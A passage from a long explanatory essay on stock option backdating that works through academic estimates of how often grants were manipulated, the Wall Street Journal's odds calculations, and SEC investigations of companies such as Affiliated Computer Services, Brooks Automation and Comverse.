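The second sample held more than 638,000 grants from August 29, 2002 to the end of 2004. Narayanan and his co-authors found that the average share-price gain in the 30 days after a grant fell from 3.4 percent before the rule to 1.6 percent after it. Heron and Lie found a larger drop at ExecuComp companies. Gains were again larger for grants with longer reporting lags.

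More than 20 percent of these grants reached the SEC late, close to Heron and Lie's figure, and about 10 percent were over a month late. The average reporting lag fell from nearly 18 days in 2002 to just over eight in 2004, according to the University of Michigan's *Executives continue to play dating games with stock options*. Narayanan and Seyhun estimated that an executive granted a million options at a typical company could increase the grant's value by about 8 percent, or $1.2 million, by reporting it 30 days late.

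When companies reported large grants more than a month late, share prices rose in the 30 days after the official grant date by about 15 percent for grants of 100,000 to 500,000 options and about 25 percent for larger ones. Most of these grants came from small companies, and 58 percent of the companies had a market value below $100 million. Only 28 percent of the grants fell in the same month as the previous year's, compared with 51 percent in the full sample.

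Narayanan and Seyhun also looked for a practice they call forward-dating, which the deadline does not prevent. Suppose the committee approves a grant on April 15, 2004, when the share price is falling, and the company leaves the grant date open. The price falls to $25 on Monday, April 26, then rises over the next two days. On Wednesday the company writes April 26 on the papers and files on time. The practice is called forward-dating because the official date comes after the committee's decision, but the company still chooses that date with two days' hindsight.

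Forward-daters should tend to file on the second day, after a price fall and before a rise. Narayanan and Seyhun (2008), in *The Dating Game*, found this pattern among grants reported on time. Forward-dating may also explain the pattern in Heron and Lie's two-day group, where a company may have made the decision weeks earlier and waited for a low. Their data cannot separate forward-dating from backdating.

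### Did executives behave better after Enron?

The rule took effect when investors, journalists and prosecutors were all paying more attention to executives, so executives might have stopped manipulating grants in 2002 even with the old deadlines. Heron and Lie accepted that the added scrutiny could have contributed, but pointed out that it doesn't explain why quick and late filers differed within the same two years.

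This answer seems right but incomplete. Public anger about Enron applied to both fast and late filers, and the price pattern appeared mainly among the late filers, which had left themselves room to pick a date. But companies chose how quickly to file. Those that filed the next day may have been the most careful ones, which also avoided spring-loading, and those that filed late may have been careless about everything. Some of the difference between the groups would then reflect the kind of company rather than the room for hindsight.

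Share prices may also have been less volatile after 2002 than in the years around the collapse of technology shares, which would have made it less profitable to choose grant dates with hindsight or inside knowledge. This could exaggerate the drop after the rule, but it would not produce the differences between grants reported after different lags in the same period.

The lag results and the before-and-after comparison therefore support each other. Someone who rejects backdating as the main cause would have to explain the drop in August 2002 and probably find a separate explanation for the late filers.

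### Smaller companies

The price pattern was strong at smaller companies even after the rule. Their stock rose 3.85 percent in the 30 days after a grant, slightly more than stock at ExecuComp companies had risen before the rule. Heron and Lie had no earlier sample of smaller companies, so they couldn't measure how much the rule had changed the pattern there. Their conclusion that backdating caused most of the old pattern is based on larger companies.

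They thought the difference might come from volatility. Prices at small companies move more, so even a few days of hindsight are worth more. They also noted that small companies get less attention from investors. *Study*, an Accounting Today news item on Narayanan and Seyhun's work, describes much longer reporting lags at small companies, which also tended to have weaker governance and fewer institutional shareholders.

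This complicates the lag test. Heron and Lie's table combines large and small companies, so the late group probably contains more small ones. If small companies also did more spring-loading, the late group would show a stronger price pattern even if nobody had backdated anything. Sorting by both size and lag would have helped. But inside knowledge alone would have to be remarkably valuable to explain average gains of 15 to 25 percent in a month, and most valuable when companies filed latest.

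### Late filing as a sign of disorder

An executive can miss the two-day deadline for innocent reasons. Heron and Lie mention procrastination and not hearing about a grant in time. The penalties also gave executives little reason to hurry. A company had to name late filers in its proxy statement, but Dye said that since 2001 the SEC had not brought a case over late filing alone. For the first year of compulsory electronic filing, the SEC even let companies omit forms that were one business day late from this disclosure, though filing them late still broke the law.

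Companies, rather than individual executives, were mostly responsible for late filing. When other executives received options on the same date as the chief executive, they filed their forms on the same day as he did in 91 percent of cases. The figure was 78 percent when the chief executive filed at least ten days after the grant. Personal forgetfulness is therefore unlikely to explain most late forms, but a disorganized legal department could explain them as well as a deliberate scheme could.

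Careless filing alone would not explain the price pattern. A company that forgets to file for six weeks should be as likely to forget after a bad grant date as after a good one, so the average abnormal return around its late grants should be close to zero. In Heron and Lie's sample, late grants showed an average abnormal fall of 3.14 percent before the grant date and a rise of 7.31 percent after it, so at least some of the companies must have had other reasons for the delay.

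Disorder and hindsight can occur together, however. A committee might agree in March to give the chief executive some options, leave the details open, and let a manager fill in the date in April. The manager picks a date when the share price was low because everyone has always done it that way. The grant date is false and the accounts are wrong, but it may be hard to show that anyone meant to deceive. Bickley and Shorter quote a former SEC enforcement lawyer, Stephen Crimmins, who expected such cases of "imprecision or outright sloppiness" to be difficult for the government. Share prices can show that people chose dates after the fact, but not what they believed about the rules.

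A late filing is weak evidence that a single grant was backdated, because about one in five filings was late and many of those must have been for grants that weren't backdated. It is stronger evidence when combined with a low price on the official grant date, a large number of options and a date that doesn't match the previous year's.

Heron and Lie recommended that companies report grants on the day they are made or the next day, and that the SEC enforce the deadline. Narayanan and Seyhun wanted the two-day deadline strictly enforced too, and would have required companies to grant options only on dates fixed in advance, such as the end of the fiscal year. Fixed dates would stop forward-dating, which faster reporting only limits. Neither change would prevent an executive from timing the company's news around the grant.

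## An estimate of how many grants were manipulated

Lie's 2005 averages could not show how many grants companies had manipulated. Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, therefore counted individual grants, checking only whether the stock did better in the month after the official grant date than in the month before.

Heron and Lie went back to the Thomson Financial database of insiders' filings and examined 39,888 grants to chief executives, presidents and board chairmen at 7,774 companies, dated from January 1996 through November 2005. Options that one company gave to several of these people on the same day counted as one grant. They estimated that companies had backdated or otherwise manipulated 13.6 percent of the grants.

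### From a count of falls to a share of grants

For each grant, the estimate uses the share's return over the 20 trading days after the grant date minus its return over the 20 trading days up to and including that date. If a share falls from $30 to $20 before the date and climbs back to $30 afterwards, the returns are −33 percent and +50 percent, a difference of +83 percentage points. If a share rises 5 percent before the date and 2 percent after it, the difference is −3 points.

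The estimate then takes four steps:

1. Someone who sets a grant date honestly doesn't know whether the next month will be better than the last one. About half of honest grants should therefore have a negative difference.
2. Manipulation puts the official date near a low, so assume that every manipulated grant has a positive difference.
3. If companies manipulated a share *p* of all grants, the negative differences come only from the remaining 1 − *p*, and only from half of those. The share of negative differences is then *q* = ½(1 − *p*).
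4. Solving for *p* gives *p* = 1 − 2*q*.

The raw counts appear in the working paper, *What fraction of stock option grants to top executives have been backdated* (2006). The difference was negative for 17,222 grants, positive for 22,623 and exactly zero for 43. So 43.2 percent were negative, and

*p* = 1 − 2 × 0.432 = 0.136, or 13.6 percent.

The working paper reaches the same estimate another way. Honest dates would have produced about 19,900 negative differences, about 2,700 more than were observed. Manipulation must have made the difference positive for those 2,700 grants. But companies presumably also manipulated grants that would have had a positive difference anyway, which doesn't change the number of negative differences. If there were equally many of these, companies manipulated about 5,400 grants in total, or 13.6 percent.

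The margin of error follows from treating each honest grant as a coin toss. In *n* tosses of a nearly fair coin, the share of tails has a standard error of about 0.5/√*n*. Any error in *q* doubles in *p*, so the standard error of *p* is about

1/√*n*.

With 39,888 grants, the standard error is about 1/200, or 0.5 percentage points, so the 95 percent range for the 13.6 percent estimate is about 12.6 to 14.6 percent. With only 100 grants, the standard error would be 10 points, and the same estimate would be weak evidence of any manipulation. An estimate of that size is two standard errors above zero only when the sample has more than 200 grants.

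As in Lie's 2005 study, the true margin of error is somewhat wider because grants made around the same time are affected by the same market movements, and one company may appear many times in the sample.

### Is the coin fair?

Heron and Lie tested the first step by replacing each grant date with a random date for the same company, three to six months earlier or later. Only 48 percent of the differences around these dates were positive, so honest dates seem to produce slightly more negative differences than positive ones. The formula would give a manipulated share of about −4 percent for the random dates. If the honest share of negatives is 52 percent rather than 50, the estimate for the real grants becomes 1 − 0.432/0.52, or about 17 percent. Heron and Lie kept the 50 percent assumption and called it slightly conservative.

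Scheduled grants give a second check. Among the 4,134 grants dated within a day of the anniversary of an earlier one, an estimated 0.9 percent were manipulated, with a margin of error that easily included zero. Among unscheduled grants, the estimate was 15.8 percent.

The assumption behind the doubling is weaker, because backdating should have been more common among grants that would otherwise have had negative differences. Heron and Lie wrote in the working paper that they had no reason to believe this, but a committee gains most from an earlier date when the share price has just risen. An honest grant made then would have followed a strong month, so its difference would probably have been negative. When the price has just fallen to a new low, the current date is already the best one available and the committee has no need to backdate. Doubling the missing number therefore overcounts backdated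 grants. If all of them would have had negative differences, the 2,700 missing grants are the whole total and the share is 6.8 percent.

Other errors push the estimate down. In 38 percent of the sample, the exercise price matched neither the closing price on the official date nor the one on the day before, so Heron and Lie could not be sure they were measuring returns around the right day. They estimated that 9.0 percent of these grants were manipulated, compared with 16.4 percent of at-the-money grants. Some of that gap reflects a real difference in manipulation, because a company that doesn't price its options at the market has less reason to falsify the date.

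A manipulated grant can also have a negative difference, contrary to the second step. Suppose the share price rises steeply in March and slowly in April, and at the end of April a company picks the lowest price of the past month, which is the one on April 1. The price rose more in the month before the official date than in the month after it, so the formula counts the grant as honest. To see how much this matters, Heron and Lie looked at grants that companies had filed two days after the official date, and so could have backdated by at most two days. Comparing the two days on either side of the date gave an estimate of 11.8 percent, while the usual 20 days gave 9.9 percent, so the longer window missed about a sixth of the manipulation detected with the shorter one.

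These errors don't cancel neatly, and 13.6 percent is best read as the right order of magnitude.

### Who manipulated grants, and when

For the rest of the analysis, Heron and Lie used the 20,322 grants that were at the money and unscheduled, where executives had a motive and an opportunity. They estimated that 18.9 percent of these grants were manipulated. The table breaks down this estimate, with standard errors from the 1/√*n* rule.

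| Unscheduled, at-the-money grants | Number | Estimated share manipulated | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated before August 29, 2002 | 13,828 | 23.0% | 0.9 |
| – technology companies | 3,418 | 32.0% | 1.7 |
| – other companies | 10,410 | 20.1% | 1.0 |
| – least volatile shares | 4,493 | 13.6% | 1.5 |
| – most volatile shares | 4,434 | 29.0% | 1.5 |
| Dated August 29, 2002 or later | 6,494 | 10.0% | 1.2 |
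| – filed within two business days | 5,002 | 7.0% | 1.4 |
| – filed late | 1,492 | 19.9% | 2.6 |

The two-day filing deadline of 2002 cut the share of manipulated grants by more than half. Among grants filed late, the share was 19.9 percent, which is within the margin of error of the old rate. The overall share fell less than the price pattern at large companies, which shrank by nearly 80 percent. This suggests that those who still chose dates with hindsight gained less from each grant.

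Manipulation was more common at companies with more to gain from it. The estimated rate was twice as high for the most volatile shares as for the least volatile, and it rose with the number of options in the grant even after Heron and Lie controlled for company size, industry and year. Before the rule, the estimated rate was 15.4 percent at companies worth over $1 billion, 27.0 percent at medium-sized companies and 23.1 percent at small ones.

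Heron and Lie also looked at auditors, who are supposed to read board minutes. No large audit firm's clients stood out for a high rate of manipulation. PricewaterhouseCoopers's clients had a lower rate than the others (p = 0.014), but one such result among six groups of auditors is not very surprising. Clients of smaller audit firms were more likely to file late.

### What else could the formula be counting?

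Any practice that tends to place grants after a weak month or before a strong one raises the estimate, because it makes the return after the grant more likely to exceed the return before it. Spring-loading does this, and so does routinely granting options after price drops. The consultants' Mondaq article on honest companies granting options when their shares look cheap also describes a practice that lowers the estimate. If a company pays a bonus in options after it has met and announced a production target, the grant will tend to follow a price rise.

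Heron and Lie answered this, as in their test of the 2002 rule, by looking at grants that companies had filed within one business day. Companies could have spring-loaded these grants but could hardly have backdated them. The sample had 1,340 negative differences and 1,347 positive ones, which gives a manipulated share of 0.3 percent.

This deals with much of the objection, but the 0.3 percent estimate has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the true figure could be 4 percent. The estimate itself would be about 4 percent if measured against the random dates, where 52 percent of differences were negative. When Heron and Lie restricted the comparison to unscheduled, at-the-money grants and controlled for other factors, the gap between one-day and two-day filers was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). Spring-loading could therefore account for a few percentage points of the total, but it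 seems unlikely to account for most of it.

### From grants to companies

A share of grants does not translate directly into a share of companies. The average company in the sample made about five grants, and it may have manipulated one, all or none of them. Heron and Lie therefore averaged the return differences for each company and applied the formula to the averages. A company with differences of +30, −4 and −8 points has an average of +6 and counts as positive. About 35 percent of the 7,774 companies had a negative average, which gives

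1 − 2 × 0.354 = 0.292.

By this estimate, 29.2 percent of companies manipulated at least one grant to a top executive during the decade. The figure was 30.1 percent for the years before the rule and 16.1 percent for the years after it. Heron and Lie suggested that about half of the companies that had manipulated grants before August 2002 continued afterward, and that very few started after that date.

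The method assumes that one manipulated grant is enough to make a company's average positive. If a company gained 5 points on a backdated grant and lost 20 on one that wasn't manipulated, its average is negative and the method counts the company as clean. Such cases and grants missing from the database push the estimate down. Spring-loading and grants after price drops push it up, as they do for single grants. With random dates, 48 percent of the averages were again positive, so averaging doesn't seem to create a false signal.

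### Grants at the lowest price of the month

Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, and the finance professors Yaniv Grinstein and Urs Peyer had meanwhile measured the same thing differently. Their main article, *Lucky CEOs and Lucky Directors* (2010), defines a grant as "lucky" if its date had the lowest share price of the calendar month. A month has about 21 trading days, so an honestly chosen date should be lucky about 5 percent of the time, or slightly more, since two days can tie for the lowest price.

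Bebchuk and his co-authors examined about 19,000 unscheduled, at-the-money grants made to chief executives at about 6,000 companies from 1996 to 2005, according to The D&O Diary's *Options Backdating Web Notes* (2006). In Harvard Magazine's *Insider Luck* (2007), Bebchuk reported that 12 percent of the grants were "lucky", meaning they fell on the month's lowest price, while only 4 percent fell on its highest. The lucky share was 15 percent before the 2002 rule and 8 percent after it. He and his co-authors estimated that about 1,150 of the lucky grants, or roughly half, were deliberately timed, as were 550 grants at the second- or third-lowest price. Together these make up about 9 percent of the sample, half of Heron and Lie's 18.9 percent for the same type of grant.

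Heron and Lie had tried a similar calculation in their working paper. They ranked each grant date's closing price within its month, counted the grants at the lowest rank, and subtracted the number expected there by chance. By this method, they estimated that 8.7 percent of grants were manipulated before the rule and 3.6 percent after it, compared with 23.0 and 10.0 percent from their own formula.

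Some of the gap arises because the monthly-low method misses some backdated grants. It catches a grant dated at the lowest price of a whole quarter, since that day is also the lowest of its month. But if a company picks the better of two days, or looks back from mid-April to mid-March, the chosen day often isn't the month's lowest. Heron and Lie's formula catches more of these cases, but it may also overcount, for the reason given earlier. If every backdated grant would otherwise have had a negative difference, the 18.9 percent falls to about 9.5 percent, close to the figure from lucky grants. A range of 9 to 19 percent for unscheduled, at-the-money grants covers both methods, and neither study establishes where in that range the true figure lies.

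The lucky-grant data separate backdating from spring-loading more clearly. Bebchuk describes a test that uses months in which the lowest and second-lowest prices were less than 1 percent apart. Inside knowledge of a coming contract would not help anyone choose between two such days, yet companies picked the lowest substantially more often, as someone looking back at the month's prices would. Grants reported within the same month were also less likely to be lucky than those reported later, and grants tended to fall on days when the whole market was low, as in Lie's 2005 study. These tests cover the full ten years, not only the quick filers after 2002, so they support Heron and Lie's reading where their own check is weakest.

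Bebchuk and his co-authors also tested whether backdating was just a habit, as some of its defenders claimed. A given company's grants were more likely to be lucky in months when the lowest price was further below the median, which made a lucky date worth more. Chief executives who received lucky grants were also paid more from other sources than comparable executives, which counts against the argument that backdating merely replaced other pay. On average, backdating to the month's lowest price added more than 20 percent to the reported value of a grant.

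Outside directors, who were supposed to supervise executive pay, received lucky grants as well. About 9 percent of some 29,000 award dates for directors fell on the day with the lowest share price of the month, and the researchers attributed about 800 of these to timing. A chief executive's grant was more likely to be lucky if the directors received options on the same day. Lucky grants were more common at companies without a majority of independent directors on the board, but such a majority reduced the chief executive's chance of a lucky grant only if the independent directors had not received lucky grants.

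### Why so few companies could be named

The two methods give very different estimates of how many companies were involved. Harvard Magazine puts the number that deliberately gave chief executives lucky grants at about 720, or 12 percent. Heron and Lie's 29.2 percent comes to nearly 2,300 companies. In March 2007, the research firm Glass Lewis counted 257 companies that had announced internal reviews or come under federal investigation, far fewer than either estimate.

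Heron and Lie expected investigators to identify only a minority of the companies involved. Outsiders don't know how far back a company looked when it chose a date, so they can't be sure which prices to compare. If the lowest price came at the start or end of that period, the fall and recovery around the grant date may be missing. A company may also have had several option plans, only some of which left room for manipulation. And a careful manager could choose the second-lowest price to avoid suspicion, which may explain some of the 550 extra grants that Bebchuk and his co-authors found just above the monthly low.

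## The Wall Street Journal's odds for individual executives

The academic studies estimated how common backdating was without naming anyone. In *The Perfect Payday*, published in March 2006, Wall Street Journal reporters Forelle and Bandler (2006) named chief executives whose options had remarkably good grant dates and calculated the odds that each had been lucky. Lie gave them the list of companies to examine, though he had warned that his method might be useless for identifying individual firms.

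The Journal's main example was Jeffrey Rich, who ran Affiliated Computer Services until 2005. The Dallas company processed paperwork for businesses and governments. All six of his grants from 1995 to 2002 were dated just before the share price rose. The grant dated October 8, 1998 gave him 500,000 options at $11.53 each. The share price fell 28 percent in the 20 trading days before that date and rose 60 percent in the 20 after it. The company said the grant anticipated his promotion to chief executive, which came four months later. It reported the grant to the SEC ten months after the official date, as the rules then allowed.

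### How the Journal scored each grant

The Journal looked at grants to each company's top executive from about 1995 to mid-2002 and went through these steps:

1. Measure how much the stock rose in the 20 trading days after the grant date.
2. Do the same for every other trading day of that year, about 252 in all, and rank the days from best to worst.
3. Turn the rank into a probability. A random date has a 1 in 252 chance of being the best day of the year, and an 8 in 252 chance of being among the best eight.
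4. Combine the executive's grants into the probability that random dates would produce his pattern or a more extreme one.

The reporters used the price after the grant because only someone choosing the date in hindsight could know that price. The 20-day period was arbitrary, but Lie and Yermack thought it reasonable. Over a whole year, ordinary price movements would obscure the effect of moving a date by a few weeks.

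Rich's six grants ranked 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, so every one fell on one of the best four days of its year. For a single random date, the chance of that is 4/252, or 1 in 63. For six independent dates it is

(1/63)⁶ ≈ 1 in 63 billion.

Six grants among the best eight days of the year would be 64 times as likely, at about 1 in a billion.

Rich's exact ranks are rarer still, but other sets of ranks would have looked just as suspicious, so step 4 has to include them. Forelle and Bandler did not explain how they decided which patterns were more extreme. One simple rule is to add up the ranks, which gives 13 for Rich. Of the 252⁶ (about 256 trillion) possible sets of six ranks, 1,716 add up to 13 or less, so the odds are 1 in 149 billion. If only totals below 13 count, 924 sets remain and the odds are 1 in 277 billion, compared with the Journal's figure of about 1 in 300 billion.

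John Emerson, a statistician at Yale, wrote the program that calculated the odds for every executive except William McGuire of the insurer UnitedHealth, whose grants were too numerous and complex for it. The Journal used an estimate for McGuire that Emerson called conservative.

| Company | Chief executive | The Journal's odds | Odds after searching 10,000 executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated Computer Services | Jeffrey Rich | 1 in 300 billion | 1 in 30 million |
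| Vitesse Semiconductor | Louis Tomasetta | 1 in 26 billion | 1 in 2.6 million |
| Comverse Technology | Kobi Alexander | 1 in 6 billion | 1 in 600,000 |
| UnitedHealth | William McGuire | 1 in 200 million or longer | 1 in 20,000 or longer |
| Brooks Automation | Robert Therrien | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 900 |

The last column is a correction explained below. Yermack, who reviewed the method for the Journal, called odds of this size "astronomical" but warned against reading them as precise figures, because they depend on how one defines a favorable date.

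### NERA's critique

Comolli and his co-authors, who worked for the economics consultancy NERA, wrote that the Journal's calculations could mislead, and that some grant patterns that look extremely unlikely "are actually very likely and should be expected."

NERA sold economic advice, including expert testimony, to corporations, law firms, governments and regulators, according to *Do Options Backdating Class Actions Settle For Less* (Patton, Jovanovic and Starykh, 2008), another paper in the same series. Shareholders were suing many companies over backdating at the time, so defendants and their lawyers were plausible customers for an argument that lucky dates prove little. That is a reason to check the argument, but it doesn't make it wrong.

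The consultants suggest, in closing paragraphs reprinted in the legal blog post *Backdating of Options* (2007), that investors may treat news of a grant as a signal to buy and so push up the price. Yermack answered this objection for his own sample by pointing out that the awards were still secret. The same answer applies here, because Affiliated Computer Services reported the October 1998 grant long after the 20-day rise.

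*Just Lucky*, a working paper on the website of the consultancy Brattle, also reports a flaw in the Journal's method and gives experimental evidence that the flaw could distort the odds in practice. But a flaw would have to distort the odds by a factor of many millions to make Rich's pattern unremarkable.

### Searching thousands of executives

The Journal started from a list of companies whose grants had preceded large gains, which is like starting from a list of lottery winners. If enough people buy tickets, somebody wins, and nobody suspects the winner of cheating just because the odds were long. The right correction therefore depends on how many executives the list was drawn from, not on how many the reporters then examined.

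Heron and Lie's database of insiders' filings covered 7,774 companies, so 10,000 chief executives is a reasonable round number. If each has a probability *p* of showing a certain pattern by luck, the chance that at least one of them does is at most

10,000 × *p*.

For Rich, this correction turns 1 in 300 billion into 1 in 30 million. It weakens the case against Therrien much more, leaving odds of 1 in 900. That result is still unlikely to be luck, but the reporters could have made different choices, such as a window other than 20 days. If we allow for 100 equally reasonable versions of the test, the odds become 1 in 9 for Therrien and 1 in 300,000 for Rich.

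If 10,000 honest executives each received six grants on random dates, about one of them would have all six among the best 54 days of the year. Rich had all six among the best four days. The Journal would have had to search about 300 billion executives to expect one pattern like his by luck.

### When companies grant after price falls

A more serious objection to the odds is that companies don't choose grant dates at random. Affiliated Computer Services told the Journal that it had granted options "when there was a natural dip in the stock price", and a director on the committee that oversaw Rich's grants said much the same.

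Suppose an honest company grants options only when its shares look cheap, which happens on 60 days a year, and suppose that all the best days of the year are among those 60. This is generous to the company, because it assumes that every big rise follows a visible dip. A random date then competes with 60 days instead of 252, so each grant is 252/60 = 4.2 times as likely to get a given high rank. Over six grants, the factor is

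4.2⁶ ≈ 5,500.

Rich's odds rise from 1 in 300 billion to 1 in 55 million. If all 10,000 companies had followed the same policy, the chance that at least one would show a pattern like his would be about 1 in 5,500.

The factor grows with the number of grants, and Comverse made eight between 1994 and 2001. If all eight fell on such days, the factor is about 97,000, and the two corrections together leave odds of about 1 in 6. A determined defender could have explained the Comverse pattern without backdating, although Comverse's records later showed that its grants had false dates.

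Rich's pattern is hard to explain even under these assumptions. A company that grants options after its share price falls knows that its shares are cheaper than they were a month earlier, but not which day will be the lowest. To have a 1 in 20 chance of matching Rich's record, a committee would have to pick one of the year's best four days about 60 percent of the time, which is implausible.

### Odds under chance and the probability of guilt

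Even if correct, the figure of 1 in 300 billion is the probability of the pattern if the dates were random, not the probability that Rich was innocent. The probability that the dates were random, given the pattern, also depends on how common date-picking is and how often date-pickers produce such a pattern.

Suppose a less extreme pattern appears for 1 in 1,000 honest executives and 1 in 10 executives who picked their dates. If 1,000 of 10,000 executives picked their dates, about 100 of them show the pattern, as do nine of the 9,000 honest ones, so about 8 percent of the executives with the pattern are honest. If only ten of the 10,000 picked their dates, one of them shows the pattern, as do ten honest executives, so about 91 percent of those with the pattern are honest. The odds of an honest executive showing the pattern by chance are 1 in 1,000 in both cases.

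Rich's odds are so long that chance can be ruled out under any plausible assumption about how common backdating was. But the calculation only compares his grant dates with random dates, and spring-loading would also produce good dates. Forelle and Bandler wrote that their analysis did not prove wrongdoing. They thought spring-loading was less likely because, at many of the companies, no obvious news came soon after the grants.

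The UnitedHealth case shows the limits of comparing grant dates with chance. In October 1999 McGuire received options, 14.6 million after later share splits, dated on the day of the year's lowest price. His 1997 and 2000 grants were also dated on the days of those years' lowest closing prices. But his 1999 employment agreement let him choose his own grant dates by telling the chairman of the compensation committee orally, so the dates would not be expected to be random. The important question was whether he gave notice on the grant date or after the price had risen, and an oral notice leaves no document to check. A member of the committee told the Journal that the 1999 grant was not backdated, and that the low share price had spurred directors to finish negotiating McGuire's contract.

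At Brooks Automation, which made equipment for chip factories, a filing provided better evidence than the odds. Therrien's grant of 233,000 options was dated May 31, 2000, when the shares fell more than 20 percent. They rose more than 30 percent the next day. On June 7 the company filed a report, signed by Therrien, of his option dealings in May. It included other transactions from May 31 but not the grant, which Brooks first reported in August. A clerk may have left the grant out by mistake, but neither luck nor a policy of granting options after price falls would explain the omission.

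### What investigators found

The SEC had already contacted Affiliated Computer Services on March 3, two weeks before the article appeared. A committee of the company's independent directors then hired a law firm, which reviewed all 73 option grants from 1994 to 2005 and more than two million pages of documents and emails, and conducted about 40 interviews. The lawyers could not interview Rich, and some electronic files from before 2000 lacked metadata showing their creation dates.

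Affiliated Computer Services' *Form 10-K* (2007), its annual report, describes how executives chose grant dates. Senior managers or the chairman, Darwin Deason, typically proposed grants when the share price looked low relative to earnings. Deason gave general approval, and Rich and two other officers, Mark King and Warren Edwards, then chose the grant date while their staff prepared the paperwork. If the price began to rise in the meantime, they often picked an earlier day when it had been low. They had memoranda misdated to look as if staff had written them at the time.

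The company's explanation to the Journal was thus partly true. It did grant options during dips, as NERA's consultants had suggested honest companies might, but the officers used hindsight to pick the best day within each dip. The investigators found no grant date earlier than Deason's go-ahead, so the officers could choose only from a limited period. They still got prices at or near the low of the quarter.

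The company restated its accounts to include $51.2 million in extra pay expense on options covering 19.4 million shares. In May 2006, it had told investors that it did not believe any director or officer had intentionally backdated options. The investigation concluded that King, who had succeeded Rich as chief executive, and Edwards, the chief financial officer, knew or should have known otherwise. Both resigned on November 26, 2006. Rich had told the Journal that his grant dates were "blind luck" and denied backdating. The company said it would consider recovering some of his profits.

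In 2010, after Xerox had bought it, Affiliated Computer Services settled charges that it had backdated options from 1995 to 2006 and falsely denied doing so, according to the SEC's *Affiliated Computer Services, Inc. Settles Charges of Stock Options Backdating* (2010).

The investigators could not conclude that anyone had used hindsight to date Deason's only individual grant, from July 2002. The company also moved the accounting dates of many other grants because committee members had signed the approvals late. The investigators did not find hindsight in those grants, so a restatement does not prove that a company picked favorable dates.

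The SEC's allegations supported the Journal's suspicion about Brooks. The SEC (2007) sued Therrien for fraud, alleging that he had gained more than $10 million. In its complaint against the company, the SEC (2008) alleged that he had backdated several grants from at least 1999 through 2001. Brooks, which settled, had understated its pay expense by $64.5 million over ten years, according to the agency's announcement (SEC, 2008).

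Mercury Interactive, the software company where investigators had found 49 misdated grants, had already lost its chief executive and two other officials, who resigned in late 2005, before the article appeared. According to the magazine CFO, the SEC alleged that Mercury had backdated all 45 grants it made to executives and employees from 1997 to April 2002, and that its general counsel or people under her direction had produced false minutes and written consents. Mercury paid a $28 million penalty without admitting or denying the charges, and the SEC also charged four former officers. If every grant in that period was backdated, Mercury had no correctly dated grants from those years to compare the odds with.

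Vitesse told the Journal that minutes documented the approval of each grant but declined to provide them. By May 2008, some defendants in a shareholder lawsuit against the company had settled, according to Patton and colleagues.

A suspicious pattern did not always lead to a finding against the company. The Wall Street Journal (December 2006) reported that several grants to Eugene Isenberg, the chief executive of the oil-services company Nabors, fell on the lowest closing price of the month or quarter. Nabors said its legal department had found "no irregularities" and showed the reporters internal documents, some of which supported the company. This is weaker than clearance by outsiders, because the company's own lawyers did the review. But documents from the time of a grant can rebut a statistical suspicion, and share prices alone can't replace them.

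### How many companies came under investigation

When *The Perfect Payday* appeared, the SEC was looking at about a dozen companies. By December 2006, at least 130 were under investigation, according to a Journal article that The Pulitzer Prizes (2007) reprinted when the newspaper won the public service award for its coverage. By April 2007 the figure was 140. Columbia Journalism Review's *Dang, That's Good* (2007) reported that eighty executives had lost their jobs and ten people faced criminal charges, and credited the Journal's series with these results. That credit is somewhat generous, since the SEC had begun investigating several of the best-known cases before the first article. But Comverse's board began its review only after the reporters asked about the company's grant dates.

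Glass Lewis used a wider definition and counted 257 companies, including those that had only announced an internal review. By May 2008, NERA had counted nearly 250, including any company that had faced a lawsuit or an official investigation, restated its accounts, or lost an executive because of backdating. Shareholders had brought federal class actions against only 37 of them. Overall, about 140 companies came under federal investigation and about 250 became publicly involved in some way.

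Two University of Houston professors later used grant dates and investment returns to screen more than 4,000 companies for backdating. They labeled 141 as having a "high probability" of it, according to Akin Gump's law firm note *Stock Option Backdating* (2009). Of these, 92 had no public link to any investigation or restatement, The Wall Street Journal (2009) reported. One of the 92 was the clothing retailer Dress Barn, whose top officials had received options at unusually low prices five times between 1996 and 2002.

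The other 49, or 35 percent, had such a link. If all of the roughly 250 companies in NERA's count had been among the 4,000 screened, the average rate would have been about 6 percent, so the screen picked out companies far more likely than average to have been investigated. It can't show how many of the other 92 were guilty. Some may have been lucky or have granted options after price falls, and others may have backdated options without anyone examining their files. By 2009, time limits on lawsuits over grants more than five years old made such an examination less likely.

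## Comverse and Apple: how approvals were given earlier dates

Investigators examined the files at Comverse Technology, a New York maker of voicemail software, and at Apple. Both companies had written approvals for their option grants, and the SEC alleged that approvals at both carried false dates. Comverse's directors signed forms on which someone had already typed a past date. According to the SEC, Apple's top lawyer had staff write minutes for a board meeting that never took place.

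Most of the detail in this section comes from allegations by the SEC, which sued three former Comverse executives in August 2006 and two former Apple executives in April 2007. All five settled, so the SEC never had to prove its allegations at trial. All three Comverse executives later pleaded guilty in criminal court, and Apple published its own findings.

### How Comverse prepared its approvals

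Comverse's bylaws let the compensation committee approve a grant either at a meeting, in person or by telephone, or by having every member sign a form called a unanimous written consent. The committee nearly always used the form. Without a meeting there was no agenda or attendance list, and the only approval date was that of the last signature, when the consent took effect.

The defendants in the SEC's *Complaint* of 2006 were Jacob "Kobi" Alexander, Comverse's co-founder and chief executive; David Kreinberg, its chief financial officer; and William Sorin, its general counsel. The SEC alleged that a typical grant went through these steps:

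1. Alexander decided to make a grant and divided the options among the company's divisions. Their heads proposed recipients, and an assistant merged the lists.
2. Alexander, helped by Kreinberg from 1998, looked back over past share prices and picked a day when the price had been low.
3. Sorin or the assistant drafted the consent form and typed in that day as the "as of" date.
4. The form and the list of recipients went to the committee members, who signed the form, left their signatures undated and sent it back.
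5. The assistant entered the grants in Equity Edge, the company's options database.

A late signature can be innocent if the committee had decided on the earlier date, but the SEC alleged that nothing had happened at Comverse on the "as of" dates. Sorin sometimes phoned a member to say that a form was on its way, but a call to one member could not count as approval because the bylaws required a quorum on the line.

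The forms had no space for the date of signing. In a sworn statement described in *Stock-Options Criminal Charge* (Forelle and Bandler, 2006), an FBI agent called this a way to conceal when the grants were really made. Two committee members told the agent that they had thought the "as of" date was the day Sorin phoned, and that they had not meant to grant options below the market price. They had an obvious motive to say so, and they could have noticed that some forms reached them weeks after the date typed on them. But they were relying on the company's own lawyer, who drafted the forms and was a fellow director.

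### The October 1999 grant and six others

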